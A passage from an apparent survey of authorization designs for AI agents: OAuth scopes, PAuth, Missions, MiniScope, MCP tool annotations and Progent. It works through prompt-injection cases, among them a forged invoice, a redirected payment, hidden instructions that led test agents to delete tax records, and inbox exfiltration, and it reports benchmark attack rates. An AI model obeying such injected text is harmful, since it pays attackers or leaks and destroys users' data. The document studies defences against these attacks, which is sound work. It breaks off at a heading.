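| SMART on FHIR | FHIR record types | US certification rules | Health records | Left to each system |
| British open banking | Standard account data | Competition regulator's order, authorised companies | Bank accounts and payments | Prescribed after customer research |
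| Consumer Data Right | Standard datasets | Law and accreditation | Banking, lending and energy | Prescribed and tested |
| OpenID Connect | Standard profile fields | Voluntary certification | Identity | Left to each service |
| P3P | Standard data categories | Nobody, in practice | Data practices of any website | Mostly left to browsers |

Shared definitions of the data seem to be necessary. Without FHIR, a hospital and an app developer could agree to use the word "observation" and still mean different things. But shared definitions aren't sufficient, since P3P also had standard data categories and didn't work.

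Agreement is easier in a narrow domain, as with the identity scopes, and companies have fewer reasons to insist on their own terms. The designers of P3P had to cover anything a website might do with data, and each industry wanted its own practices described favourably.

Most of the successes also had legal force behind them. OpenID Connect is the exception, and it spread because both developers and login services benefited from it. A regulator or certifier probably matters most when companies would otherwise gain by keeping their own vocabularies. The regulator or certifier also has to check what companies do, which TRUSTe did not.

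SMART and OpenID Connect spread without prescribing the wording users would see, so their adoption is harder to credit to wording tested with users. Good wording can help people understand a permission vocabulary, but services can adopt one that few users understand.

Perhaps the most important difference is who enforces the terms. If an app asks a British bank for Transactions Basic, the bank withholds the names of payees, so the app gains nothing by understating what it wants. A website could get away with a false P3P policy because the browser couldn't see what the site did with the data. The successful vocabularies have the same weakness once data leaves the server. A bank can't stop an app from selling data it has already received, which is why Britain and Australia also regulate the companies that receive data.

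Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, especially since several conditions usually occurred together. For example, a regulator that can compel banks to share data can also make them agree on how to define that data.

None of these vocabularies would cover both the payment to the plumber and the mailbox that holds the invoice.

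## Can permission be tied to a task instead of an API?

A user could cover both halves of the plumber's errand by authorizing the errand itself. The user approves "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and pay it, up to $200", and each service determines which calls that instruction allows. Researchers have built a prototype that does roughly this, and it blocked every off-task call in its tests. But it works best when the instruction contains every detail, and this one leaves out the payee's account and the exact amount.

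### The argument against finer scopes

Sharma and colleagues argue that services can't fix broad scopes by splitting them. Their argument has three premises:

1. A scope authorizes an operator, such as transferring money.
2. A task needs particular operands, such as $100 and Bob.
3. Operands have too many combinations to list, many are numbers, and some don't exist until the task is under way.

If all of this is true, no list of scopes written in advance can authorize exactly what a task needs.

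Most scopes do authorize only operators, but OAuth doesn't require this. A SMART scope for laboratory results includes an operand, the category of record.

Tasks don't always have particular operands either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending ceiling, the acceptable airports or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The user has left those choices to the agent, so the best anyone can do is set limits on them.

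The number of combinations is less of an obstacle when permissions are built from reusable terms and fields. The imaginary office service needed 324 labels, but only 23 terms if users could combine them. A payment mandate can cover any amount with one field for the maximum.

Permissions are much harder to write when the agent has to compute a value during the task. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, nobody can write the amount into a permission until the agent has looked up the balance. Setting a maximum amount would still allow wrong amounts below it.

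Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) can state an exact amount and payee. Sharma and colleagues object that the user would have to approve every call separately, but one RAR request can cover several payments when the user knows the limits in advance. The objection is fair when the agent must compute a value, because it has to fetch the balance, work out the payment and then ask. Asking at that point may be the better design for a single payment, since the user sees the actual amount, but the prompts add up in longer tasks. Of the 100 tasks the researchers tested, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 at least five.

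So the argument works against any fixed list of scopes, but it doesn't show that services have to read instructions in English. A bank could define a RAR type with a field for a formula, such as "balance divided by four". The bank would then need a way to trust the balance the agent reported.

### How PAuth checks a payment

The researchers' own system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), has both a formula and a way to trust the numbers in it. Suppose the instruction is "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account":

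1. The user signs the text, so the agent can't change it. Both banks receive the signed text and descriptions of each other's tools.
2. A language model at each bank translates the instruction into a short program. The model sees nothing from the web or the user's email, so text hidden there can't reach it directly.
3. Ordinary software strips out everything that doesn't affect the bank's own call. The researchers call the remainder a *slice*. Chase's slice is:

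   ```
   Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)
   ```

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed *envelope*, which also records the call that produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4, and compares the result with the request.

| What the agent requests | What Chase does |
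|---|---|
| $100 to Citi, with Citi's envelope | Makes the payment |
| $101 to Citi | Asks the user |
| $100 to anyone else | Asks the user |
| $100 to Citi, with a forged envelope | Drops the call |

The language model works only once, before the agent makes any calls. After that, ordinary code does the checks. If the model can't produce a valid program after two retries, the bank authorizes nothing without asking the user.

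Slices can also include conditions. In one shopping task, the user wanted to buy the cheapest item under $80, or nothing if every item cost more. The instruction didn't give the payment amount, so the bank had to check signed values from the shop. The item had to be within budget and in the cart, and the payment had to equal the cart total.

Chase's model can read the description of Citi's `getBalance` tool, so the two banks don't need a common permission vocabulary for this. That makes PAuth unusually portable, at least among services that install it.

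The rules that Chase enforces cover the tool, its operands, any conditions and the earlier calls they depend on, but not how often the agent has used them. It is therefore unclear what would stop a hijacked agent from making the correct $100 payment twice.

### What the tests showed

Sharma and colleagues took most of their tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and added some shopping tasks. They also wrote 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks to finish without asking the user for approval. It blocked each of the 634 adversarial calls, and the service then asked the user, who could still approve the call.

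The perfect score for legitimate tasks came after the researchers had filled in missing details. For example, they added an amount of $1,200 to the task "Please check and update my rent payment for the next month." With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks finished without a prompt, and the other 29 needed the user's approval.

A system that looks for an exact match should reject a changed amount, so the 634 blocked calls mostly confirm that the software works as designed. The translation results are more informative. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct program for every completed instruction, and three other models did so for the smaller sets they tried. Two of the researchers checked the slices by hand, but they acknowledge that these tasks were favorable, since most were clear and every necessary tool was available.

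*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers themselves listed the permitted actions and resources for each task. This tests enforcement without relying on a model to interpret anything, but ordinary users would need someone to write those limits.

### When the instruction is unclear

PAuth assumes that the user's instruction has only one meaning. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much even for a clear task like "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". They are right about OAuth, but once a service uses the user's sentence as its security policy, misreading that sentence becomes a security problem.

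They expect most translation errors to be harmless, because a wrong slice is unlikely to match the agent's wrong call. That is reasonable for random errors, but the agent and the bank may run similar models, which could misread the same sentence in the same way. If the user has two friends called Alex, both models might pick the wrong one, and the payment would go through without a prompt.

The text can also contain more than the user meant to say. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) points out that people may paste in web page material that contains hidden instructions. A PAuth user who did this would sign the attacker's instructions along with their own.

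PAuth therefore relies on the user to review every task carefully before submitting it. One review is much less work than approving five calls, and it comes while the user still remembers what they wanted. But the studies of consent screens and agent prompts give little reason to expect users to read carefully every time.

PAuth also requires each service to run a language model. The cost is small, averaging 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task depending on the model, but each service has to pay it separately. Websites don't all have to adopt PAuth at once, because an organisation could run a trusted proxy that checks the agent's calls and forwards them to an unmodified website with an ordinary OAuth token.

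### A forged invoice

Suppose the invoice in the user's mailbox is the forged one for $195. To pay it, the agent has to read the amount and account number from the message. PAuth can't predict what a language model will read in a document, so the bank's slice has blanks for those two values. No payment can match a blank, so the bank asks the user whether to send $195 to that account.

The agent can also read the invoice first and rewrite the instruction with the amount and account number highlighted. The user confirms the new text before the agent submits it. Either way, the user has to notice that the account isn't the plumber's. If they don't, PAuth will allow payment only to the forger's account.

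Signed values alone wouldn't solve this. The mail provider can prove that a message contained a certain account number, but not that the plumber wrote it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, which is also a source of hostile instructions.

The bank's own records would be a better source for the recipient's account. In one PAuth test, the user asked the agent to refund $10 to a friend, and the slice required the recipient to be whoever had sent the matching payment. A user who had paid the plumber before could similarly tell the agent to use the account from the last payment. The agent might still pay the wrong amount because of the forged invoice, but the money would go to the real plumber. This doesn't help with a plumber the user has never paid.

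The forged invoice also differs from an ordinary prompt injection. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's rent payment from $1,100 to $1,200. An attacker has added an instruction to redirect the user's Spotify payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission to use that tool allows both, but a permission limited to the rent payment blocks the Spotify change. If the attacker instead changes the rent in the notice to $1,500, the narrower permission doesn't help, because the agent is still updating the rent payment, only with a false amount.

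### What each service learns

With ordinary OAuth, the agent receives the user's whole instruction, but the bank receives only the agent's calls. With PAuth, the bank receives the instruction too. The PAuth paper describes sending it only to the services involved in the task, but the prototype sends it to every connected server. An instruction to pay a divorce lawyer would therefore also go to a recipe server if one were connected.

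Services also receive some of each other's data. Chase receives the $400 Citi balance, although it could have calculated that from the $100 payment and the instruction to pay a quarter of the balance. A spending limit may be more sensitive, because if the plumber's payment service received the instruction, it would learn that the user was willing to pay up to $200.

A service can't check an agent's calls against an instruction it hasn't read, so Sharma and colleagues consider it unavoidable that the service sees the task. But a proxy could read the instruction and check the calls instead, without showing the instruction to the service. The user would then have to trust whoever ran the proxy with both the instruction and the OAuth tokens.

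### Approving a mission

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, a draft from July, ties OAuth tokens to an approved task without asking every service to interpret the instruction:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a structured description of the task, including its goal, the services it needs and an expiry date.
2. The authorization server works out the permissions the task needs and writes them in RAR's format.
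3. The user sees those permissions alongside the goal and approves them. The server records the approved task as a *Mission*.
4. The agent receives access tokens that carry some or all of the permissions and the Mission's ID.
5. The server issues new tokens only while the Mission is active. If the user revokes it, existing tokens work until they expire, which takes five minutes in the draft's example.

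In that example, the goal is "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." The server derives one permission to read invoices from those three months and another to post adjustments. The second permission only allows writing journal entries in the company's accounting system, up to $500 each.

Even this short translation changes the meaning slightly. The goal said "under $500", but a maximum of $500.00 would normally allow exactly $500. A cent rarely matters, but a similar error could change the payee or folder. The draft sensibly requires the consent screen to show the derived permissions, so the user approves them and not just the goal.

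Authorization servers can derive different permissions from the same description, so McGuinness recommends that the agent propose exact permissions and the server only narrow them. The draft defines five shared limits, covering the amount, two issue dates, the customer account an action belongs to, and the recipient's internet domain. If a service that supports Missions can't enforce a limit, it must refuse the request. The draft leaves a registry of standard task types for later.

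Missions suit open-ended tasks better than exact slices do. Someone who asks an agent to reconcile a customer's ledger can't list every invoice in advance, but they can limit the agent to that customer and cap each adjustment.

The looser limits leave more room for mistakes, because the Mission system doesn't check whether each action serves the goal. An agent could post ten wrong $499 adjustments, totaling $4,990, without exceeding its permission. A companion draft proposes limits on the total, but McGuinness leaves checking individual actions to a separate layer of software. A hijacked agent could also copy data it's allowed to read into a document it's allowed to write to, even if the user never wanted the data there.

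For the plumber's errand, a Mission with a $200 maximum would still let the agent pay the forged $195 invoice. None of the five shared limits restricts who gets paid, so the bank would have to define a limit that does.

Alice's assistant would also have to ask again on Tuesday to book the park, because a Mission's permissions can't grow without a new approval. The consent screen would show the goal, which is better than showing `parks.book` alone. But the agent supplies the goal, and a hijacked agent could supply a misleading one, whereas with PAuth the user signs the words directly.

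### Finding the smallest set of scopes

PAuth and Missions need changes to the services or their authorization servers, but MiniScope, the system by Zhu and colleagues, works with existing scopes. The agent submits a plan of the API calls it wants to make, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that permits them all. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks the user for them. It also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

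MiniScope gives every scope a cost equal to the number of API calls it permits. If *x(s)* is 1 when it chooses scope *s* and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is:

```
Minimise:    the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes
Subject to:  for each call in the plan, at least one
             chosen scope permits it
```

Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A permits the first call and three others, scope B permits the second and three others, and scope C permits both and four others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, which permit 4 + 4 = 8 calls. Scope C permits only 6, so MiniScope chooses C.

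Zhu and colleagues tested this on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Leading models from 2025 chose the smallest set of scopes only 70% to 83% of the time when they had to work it out themselves. They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more scopes than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only had tools for reading mail, but its scopes permitted 50 API calls, including ones that change and delete mail. Scopes permitting 32 would have been enough.

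In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real people took part, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether they would read the prompts.

The smallest set of permissions for a task can also be a matter of opinion. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had at least two sufficient sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other.

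For example, an agent can read the details of a BigQuery database project with either of two Google scopes. The `bigquery` scope permits 286 API calls across 10 services, including some that change data. The read-only scope permits 565 calls across 27 services. MiniScope's method would favor `bigquery` because it permits fewer calls, but a user who mainly feared losing data would prefer the read-only scope. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request, which is honest but gives that person another choice to understand.

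Choosing the right scope also doesn't control what the agent does with it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop an agent from using a permitted tool with different operands, so it would allow both the rent increase and the redirected Spotify payment.

### Asking once for a whole workflow

Jia and Peng propose scope aggregation, which means requesting all of a workflow's scopes together. This also starts from a plan, but its main purpose is to reduce the number of consent screens. It would require each tool's description to list the scopes the tool needs.

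Asking for scopes step by step rarely changes which ones the agent ends up with, but it does change how long the agent holds each one. In Xu's tests on 23,448 generated Google workflows, asking this way led to the smallest set of scopes for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and limiting access over the whole life of a task. A simple example shows why both matter. Suppose a task has three ten-minute steps, and each needs a different scope. One scope held for one minute counts as one scope-minute:

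| How the agent gets access | Scopes held in each step | Scope-minutes | Consent screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds only the scope for the current step | 1, 1, 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Adds scopes as needed and keeps them | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Gets all three at the start | 3, 3, 3 | 90 | 1 |
| Gets all three, then drops each after use | 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 1 |

Dropping scopes after use requires two fewer consent screens than MCP's current step-up rule and gives the agent no more total access. But Jia and Peng rely on the agent to exchange its token for a narrower one after each step, and a hijacked agent could keep the broader token. MiniScope is safer in this respect because it runs separately from the agent and discards permissions at the end of a session, unless the user has chosen "Always allow".

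Both approaches depend on the quality of the agent's plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent often can't finish its plan until it has seen some results, and that different plans for the same goal need different permissions. An agent writing a report could process the records on the user's computer, or it could send them to an outside service, which would require permission to share them. Even the smallest set of scopes for the second plan would grant more than the user's goal requires.

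## Could a few shared labels for risk do the job?

MCP already has four yes-or-no labels, called tool annotations, that mean nearly the same thing on every server. A server can attach them to each of its tools to show the client whether the tool only reads, can destroy something, is safe to repeat, and deals with the outside world. A developer can add them in a few minutes. But they describe what a tool can do, not what the user wants done with it, and so far few servers and clients have used them reliably.

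### Four labels and their defaults

MCP introduced the labels in March 2025. A year later Model Context Protocol's maintainers assessed them in a post called *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, which explains what a client might do with each one:

| Label | What it tells the client | If the server leaves it out | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | Assume it makes changes | Skip the confirmation if the tool only reads |
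| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Assume they can | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | Assume it isn't | Retry after a failure if it is |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Assume it does | Check the results for hostile instructions |

The defaults are cautious, so a client that followed them would treat an unlabelled tool as one that might delete things, even if it only tells the time. But the labels don't affect scopes, so a tool labelled read-only may still require a token that allows writing.

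Each service has to define `files:write` for itself, but `readOnlyHint` doesn't need a separate definition for each service. `openWorldHint` is less portable than `readOnlyHint`, because "outside" might mean beyond the user's computer on one server and beyond the company's network on another.

### Labelling the plumber's errand

Suppose the agent has one tool for searching the user's mail and another for paying the invoice. An honest developer might label them like this:

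| | `search_email` | `pay_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Yes | No |
| Destructive | Doesn't apply | Debatable |
| Idempotent | Doesn't apply | Only if the service ignores duplicates |
| Open-world | Yes | Yes |

Whether a payment is "destructive" is debatable because the maintainers contrast the word with "additive". A payment adds a transaction to the account and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably say it isn't destructive. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts moving money as destructive, and most users would probably agree after the money had left their account.

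The idempotent label matters when something goes wrong and the agent has to decide whether to repeat a call. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again and pays the invoice twice. The client can learn from the label that repeating the call is unsafe, but not whether the first payment went through. The label also has no field for an ID that would let the bank recognise the second request as a repeat.

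The labels contain nothing specific to the errand. They don't include the plumber's name, the $140 total or the $200 ceiling, and the forged $195 invoice wouldn't change any label. They also don't indicate that the mailbox is private. A tool for sending email could have the same four labels as `pay_invoice`.

### Believing the label

The people who designed the labels argued about whether clients could use them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The group settled on calling the labels hints. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a server the client trusts.

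Only the reassuring labels need much trust, though. If a client believes an unknown server that labels a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt at worst. But if the client skips the prompt because the server labels the tool read-only, and the label is false, the tool could delete the user's files. Unfortunately, the reassuring labels are also the ones that reduce the number of prompts.

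The labels are more useful when a company runs both the server and the client. The company can check what its own tools do, then write a rule such as "no destructive tools without approval". According to the maintainers, few clients make this distinction, and most assume that a user who installed a server trusts it.

That trust can also go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, reports that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, and two in five did so silently. A client that checked a tool's labels at installation would have to check them again after each change.

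### How many servers use them

How common labels appear to be depends heavily on which servers researchers count. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from MCP's official registry and tried to start each one. Only 195 ran. Of those, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, leaving 58.8% of the 2,766 tools unlabelled. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the unlabelled share was 41.5%, so studies of popular servers probably make labelling look more common than it is.

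Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from remote servers and found that 74% had at least one label. But a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, the share with at least one label fell to 52.8%. In a smaller sample, from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) had labels.

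Only 3.1% of the tools in the large census were declared destructive. Many tools only look things up, so the low figure doesn't prove that servers are hiding dangerous ones. However, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis in which tools that change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

Yao and colleagues checked the code as well as the labels, and estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, and another 20% have only the label. Some destructive tools are labelled read-only or non-destructive, which is worse than having no label. If every client accepted such labels and asked for approval before running any other tool, at least 10.6% of the combinations of destructive tool and client in the study would still run without approval.

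Some of those labels may be defensible. The study used language models to classify the tools, and human reviewers found that the models had counted a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

### What clients do with them

A label has no effect unless a client acts on it. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source clients, including toolkits for building agents, and found that 32 had no approval step by default. In 39 of the 41, a "destructive" label made no difference. Some of those clients asked for approval regardless of the label, and the rest ignored it. Only OpenAI's Codex clearly based its approval decision on the labels.

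The researchers also built a server with a `delete_note` tool that they labelled destructive. They hid an instruction in the list of notes telling the agent to delete the user's tax records as well. They tested five inexpensive models in four toolkits, and one model never followed the hidden instruction. The other four tried to delete the records 180 times and succeeded every time.

Clients could fix much of this by following MCP's cautious defaults. Across the study's 25 finished applications, 60.7% of pairings between a destructive tool and an application had no enforced approval. (Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%.) If the 25 applications asked for approval for every tool that wasn't labelled safe, the 60.7% figure would fall to 5.4%, or somewhat more counting the tools the researchers' software missed.

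But users would also see more prompts. The researchers' software had flagged some tools that turned out to be harmless, and the share of pairings in which the user had to approve one of these would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People quickly stop reading prompts, so this increase could undo part of the benefit. Better labels on harmless tools would reduce the number of prompts, provided clients had a reason to trust those labels.

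### App privacy labels

Phone app stores have tried self-declared labels on a much larger scale. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare which data their apps collect and whether they link it to the user or use it for tracking. Google Play introduced a similar system in 2022.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues tested Apple's labels in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). They opened 1,687 iPhone apps and compared the data each one sent with its label. At least 276 (16%) sent data that they hadn't declared. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers didn't log in or use any features. Apple reviews apps before listing them, but evidently it wasn't checking whether the labels matched the data sent.

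Some of the errors are honest mistakes. Cranor, who had worked on P3P, was also on a team that watched 12 iPhone developers fill in privacy labels for their own apps. The developers reported too much data collection in some cases and too little in others, partly because they misunderstood Apple's definitions. An MCP developer deciding whether a payment is "destructive" has the same difficulty with far less guidance.

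Another study that Cranor worked on, *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022), interviewed 24 iPhone users. The users found the labels' structure confusing and some terms unfamiliar, and they couldn't see how the labels related to their phones' permission settings. Twenty-four people are too few to show how common these problems are, but the interviews suggest that the term "open-world" would need some testing before it appears on an approval screen.

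MCP's labels depend less on ordinary users, because software can act on them directly. That makes a false label more dangerous. A misleading privacy label may persuade someone to install an app, but a false `readOnlyHint` can remove the prompt that would have stopped a deletion. Developers also have a motive to mislabel their tools if doing so avoids a prompt, much as websites used made-up P3P policies to get cookies past Internet Explorer.

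### Safe tools in a dangerous combination

Even accurate labels would miss a risk that comes from using tools together. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads content a stranger may have written, and can send information out. The stranger can use prompt injection to get the agent to send them the private data.

`search_email` supplies two of the three, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Yet its read-only label is correct, and a client that trusts the mail provider may let the agent use the tool without asking the user. If the user connects a messaging tool a month later, the mail tool's labels stay the same, but a hijacked agent can now send the mail elsewhere.

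No single server can label this risk, because it has no information about what else the user has connected. The client has that information, but the current labels are not detailed enough. `openWorldHint` covers both reading a stranger's message and sending a message, and no label marks private data. Separate labels for reading and sending would help. If the client also kept a record of what had happened in a session, it could require approval for outgoing messages once the agent had read both private data and outside content.

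However, an assistant that works with email will reach that point almost immediately. The plumber's errand requires all three capabilities, because the agent has to search a private mailbox, read a message from outside and send a payment. A rule against the combination would block the errand, and a rule requiring approval would bring the user back to a prompt, which would need to show the payee and the amount.

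### Proposals for more labels

In March 2026 MCP's maintainers listed five open proposals:

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels for private, sensitive or suspicious data, on results as well as tools |
| Comprehensive Tool Annotations | A broader set of labels for company policies and user interfaces |
| `unsafeOutputHint` | By its name, a warning about a tool's output |
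| `secretHint` | By its name, a label for secrets |
| `trustedHint` | By its name, a label for trust |

The trust and sensitivity proposal, from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, deals most directly with combinations. According to SamMorrowDrums's summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a server could label individual search results, and the sensitivity markers would persist through the session. A mail server could then mark a medical result as private without marking a newsletter as private too. The server would still have to recognise the medical result, and the client would still have to trust the server's labels.

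The maintainers suggested five questions for judging any new label:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Is it useful if the client doesn't trust the server?
3. Could a company use a private field instead?
4. Does it help a client reason about tools in combination?
5. Is it a hint, or does its value depend on its being true?

The last question rules out using labels to set spending limits. Labeling a payment tool as limited to $200 is useless unless something enforces the limit. The maintainers would put such guarantees in the authorization system or in the software that runs the tools. They also advise against relying on a label to prevent data theft. Network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) can prevent it much better.

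A Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group took up the proposals in April. Its *Tool Annotations Charter* adds some options, including a check before each call. This could help with a tool that both reads and deletes files, because a fixed label has to describe the worst the tool can do, while a check could describe the particular call. The group can only make recommendations, and its charter leaves open whether MCP needs "a few well-defined hints" or a richer vocabulary.

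None of the five proposals is on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's list of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027. Under the schedule in the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), proposals have to be final about two and a half months before a release, so a label that isn't ready by mid-January will probably have to wait until the following September.

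### Rules from the website

Many agents use websites through a browser, where there may be no MCP server to label anything. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that websites publish a file, `agent-permissions.json`, listing what agents may do there. They modelled it on `robots.txt`, which tells search engines which pages they may visit.

If the plumber had a website with a payment button, its file might include this rule:

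```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#pay-invoice",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

An agent may click the button only after a person confirms. Other rules can limit how often an agent acts, for example to ten posts an hour. For behaviour that doesn't correspond to a single button, the site can write guidelines in English, such as "MUST NOT send direct messages to users". It can also direct agents to an MCP server or another interface made for software.

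This is more expressive than four labels, and the verbs are portable, though the selectors aren't, because `#pay-invoice` is the name of a button on one website. But the agent's browser can look up the button on the page and block a forbidden click, so the language model doesn't have to interpret the rule. The English guidelines depend on the model to interpret them, and a malicious site could use them for prompt injection.

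Compliance is voluntary, but Marro and colleagues expect many agent developers to cooperate because websites would otherwise block their agents, as many sites already do. They acknowledge that the file suits shops and booking services better than sites that rely on advertising, which lose money when software visits instead of people.

An agent needs permission from both the website and the user, but `agent-permissions.json` only has a place for the website's. The plumber's site may allow payments from agents, but that doesn't mean this user has agreed to pay $195. The user may also want an agent to compare prices on a site that forbids it.

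The two can also overlap, so a user who had already approved one payment of up to $200 would still have to confirm it under the plumber's rule. The website would have to trust the agent's report that someone had confirmed it.

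## Can one vocabulary be both expressive and understandable?

Adding terms to a permission vocabulary can make grants tighter, but it can also make them harder for the approver to understand. If a service adds new terms and keeps the old ones, the smallest grant that covers a task will allow no more actions than before. But the approver has to understand each term in the grant, how the terms combine, and what the missing ones would have allowed.

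Expressiveness and understandability conflict less than this suggests. "Pay Riverside Plumbing $140, once" is more restrictive than "write access to bills" and easier to understand. Hossain's volunteers also approved fewer unsafe requests when prompts contained more detail, although they took about twice as long. The main drawback of familiar details, such as names and amounts, is that they take the user more time.

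Conditions and exceptions are harder to follow. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments during business hours only. The invoice must also have approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. It is easy to write the exception as a separate rule, which changes the meaning:

```
Intended:  business hours AND (approved invoice OR corporate network)
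Mistaken:  (business hours AND approved invoice) OR corporate network
```

The mistaken version would let a manager on the corporate network pay an unapproved invoice at midnight. Both versions use the same three terms, so a smaller vocabulary wouldn't make the mistake easier to spot.

### Two layers

Many designers try to avoid the trade-off by giving people and machines different descriptions of the same permission. The user sees a few familiar terms, the server enforces precise rules, and a translation connects them. British open banking uses wording that its standards body wrote in advance. Nobody can do that for every task an agent might do, so newer systems often use a language model to translate.

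In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner compare 21 proposed systems at three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Approaches, from least user control to most |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone states the policy, on screen or inside the system | No policy, plain language, security labels such as "private", fixed choices, structured rules, the user's own code |
| Derivation | The system turns the user's input into its internal policy | A model predicts the policy, a model translates the user's words, ordinary code translates them, the system uses the user's policy unchanged |
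| Enforcement | The system detects violations | Trusting the agent, relying on the tool provider, asking a model, running code that a model wrote, running ordinary code, asking the user |

Twelve of the systems are designed to keep the user's effort low, eleven use formal specifications, and twelve enforce policies deterministically, meaning that the same policy and action always produce the same decision. According to Michael and Roesner, none fully combines all three. They think AC4A and Prudentia come closest, but AC4A lacks a concrete formal specification and Prudentia prompts the user too often.

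That finding may be slightly too strong, because the survey lists a system called FORGE under all three headings. Its users write policies in plain language, a model translates them into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces the rules. A system with all three properties can still enforce the wrong policy if the model misunderstands the user. None of the 21 systems has a mathematical proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

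### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. For the plumber's invoice, a rule might be:

```
allow pay_invoice when { payee == "plumber-17" and amount <= 200 }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, software that can prove logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call the old ones didn't. If they would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

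In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding the necessary tools, which requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that name. This only narrows the policy, so Progent applies it.
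4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing `send_email`, the solver detects the extra access and Progent asks for approval again.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The simulated user in that test approved every expansion, so careful approvals can't explain the result. Most of the reduction came from the model's initial policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5% before any updates.

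The solver can detect that an updated policy allows more access, but not whether that access is justified. The useful change in step 2 and the attack in step 4 both lead to a request for more access, and the user has to tell them apart. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which makes it more realistic to expect users to read each request carefully.

Progent's rules also apply to each call separately, so the example above would allow several $200 payments. The rule works only for a tool named `pay_invoice` with those inputs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand and recommends having a separate, isolated model evaluate updates.

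### AC4A

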